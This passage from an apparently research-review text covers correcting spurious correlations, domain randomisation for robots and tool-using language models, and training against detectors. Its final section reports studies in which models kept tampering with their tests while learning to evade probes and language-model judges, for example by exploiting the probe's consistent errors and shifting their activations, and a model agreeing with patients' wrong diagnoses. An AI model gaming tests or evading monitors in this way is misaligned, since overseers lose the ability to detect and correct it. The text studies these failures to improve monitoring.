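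In the corner maze, this method worked when 1% of levels broke the pattern, while ordinary random sampling needed about 10%. The most advanced version, which edits levels and uses the exact best possible return, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But when it used estimated regret, it did worse than random sampling in the game with keys and chests. High returns are hard to reach by chance there, so the estimate is much too low. The method also needs a generator that can produce pattern-breaking levels. When the original levels included none, it succeeded only if its edits could create them.

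An earlier experiment rewarded an agent directly for finding counterexamples. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, used a grid world where food restores health and keys open chests. Because the key was near the food, the agent usually held a key when it ate. A simple model fitted to this data concluded that keys improve health. The researchers then trained the agent to make that model's predictions fail, with the reward

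$$R_t = \sum_i \big(f_i^t - \hat f_i^t\big)^2$$

where f<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> is the true value of quantity i at step t, such as health, and f̂<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> is the model's prediction. To earn this reward, the agent could use up its key on a chest and then eat. Refitting the model to the new data recovered the correct cause more often than data from random play or from an agent trained on the game's own reward.

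Two other designs targeted a particular link or quantity in the model. They worked quickly when the target was right but became unreliable as the environment grew. The experiment used hand-built features in a very small world and corrected a model of the environment, not the agent's policy. A developer could still use such an agent to look for situations in which two entries on the list differ.

### Domain randomisation

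Domain randomisation varies many properties of a simulator at once, so that a model can't rely on their particular values. Robotics researchers use it to prepare models for the real world. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the visual version to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

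In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot walked successfully in 41% of tests when trained without visual randomisation and 90% when trained with it. Varying only the lighting raised success to 87%, while varying only the camera raised it to 48%. The test scenes also varied in lighting and camera position, so the training closely matched the tests.

Which properties are worth varying depends on the task. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background or lighting. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports that success fell below 70% without variation in the soil or in the obstacles' physical properties, and to about 80% without variation in the camera. Success was much lower when only factors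 such as the obstacle's starting position varied. Adding a lot of randomness is therefore not enough if it misses the property that matters, as happened in CoinRun, whose generator varied almost everything else.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models that use tools. They defined 22 disturbances, including typing errors in the request, duplicate tools, misleading tool descriptions and tools that fail on the first call. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on examples containing 16 of these disturbances, leaving out the tool failures.

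Misleading names and descriptions lowered the model's accuracy by 45.0 percentage points before the new training and by 33.1 points after it. The loss from tool failures shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points even though the training included no tool failures, apparently because the model gave up less often. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks and the loss from duplicate tools stayed about the same. These results come from one small model and 199 single-turn tasks, counted before the disturbances were applied.

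In a further experiment, randomisation gave some protection against a disturbance left out of training, but including that disturbance helped more. On tasks with misleading descriptions, the original model was right 18.8% of the time. Training on other kinds of disturbance raised this to 23.0%, and including misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%.

### Training against the detector

Penalising a model whenever a detector fires can teach the model to avoid triggering the detector while still using the shortcut, as happened with Jiang and colleagues' word-frequency classifier.

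Wong and colleagues tested this in a coding environment where a small model could tamper with its tests. They penalised the model whenever a probe or a language-model judge detected hacking, but most runs still ended in hacking. With the probe, the model first exploited cases that the probe had misclassified from the start. Later the model's activations shifted so that the probe responded less. A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training.

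The pattern of a detector's errors mattered more than their number. The researchers simulated detectors by flipping correct labels at random, and versions with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. A real detector makes the same mistake each time, so a model can learn it, while random errors have no pattern to learn.

More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations, although some hacking continued in cases the probe already missed. Easier problems also reduced hacking, with or without a detector. In a medical chat environment, combining such changes reduced the model's agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues still warn that better monitoring is "not a substitute for careful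 environment design".

Other results are more favourable to training on internals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models directly to lower a probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, harmful models lowered the score but kept complying with harmful requests. Refitting the probe after every update improved behaviour. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly afterwards. On harmful requests, however, the models rarely refused outright and often produced disrupted text.

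*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the original probe remained useful after preference optimisation but not after supervised fine-tuning. Retrained probes were accurate in both cases. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe scores as the reward for making factually correct claims.

These successes involved honesty, toxicity and harmful requests, for which researchers had examples of both good and bad behaviour. Artifacts are harder because ordinary training data don't include both kinds of example. Suppose a developer penalises the CoinRun agent whenever a feature for the end of the level is active. The agent can still earn full reward by running right, and nothing in the levels trains it to look for the coin. Refitting the probe would help only if the developer had levels with the coin elsewhere, and the developer could train the agent on those levels instead.
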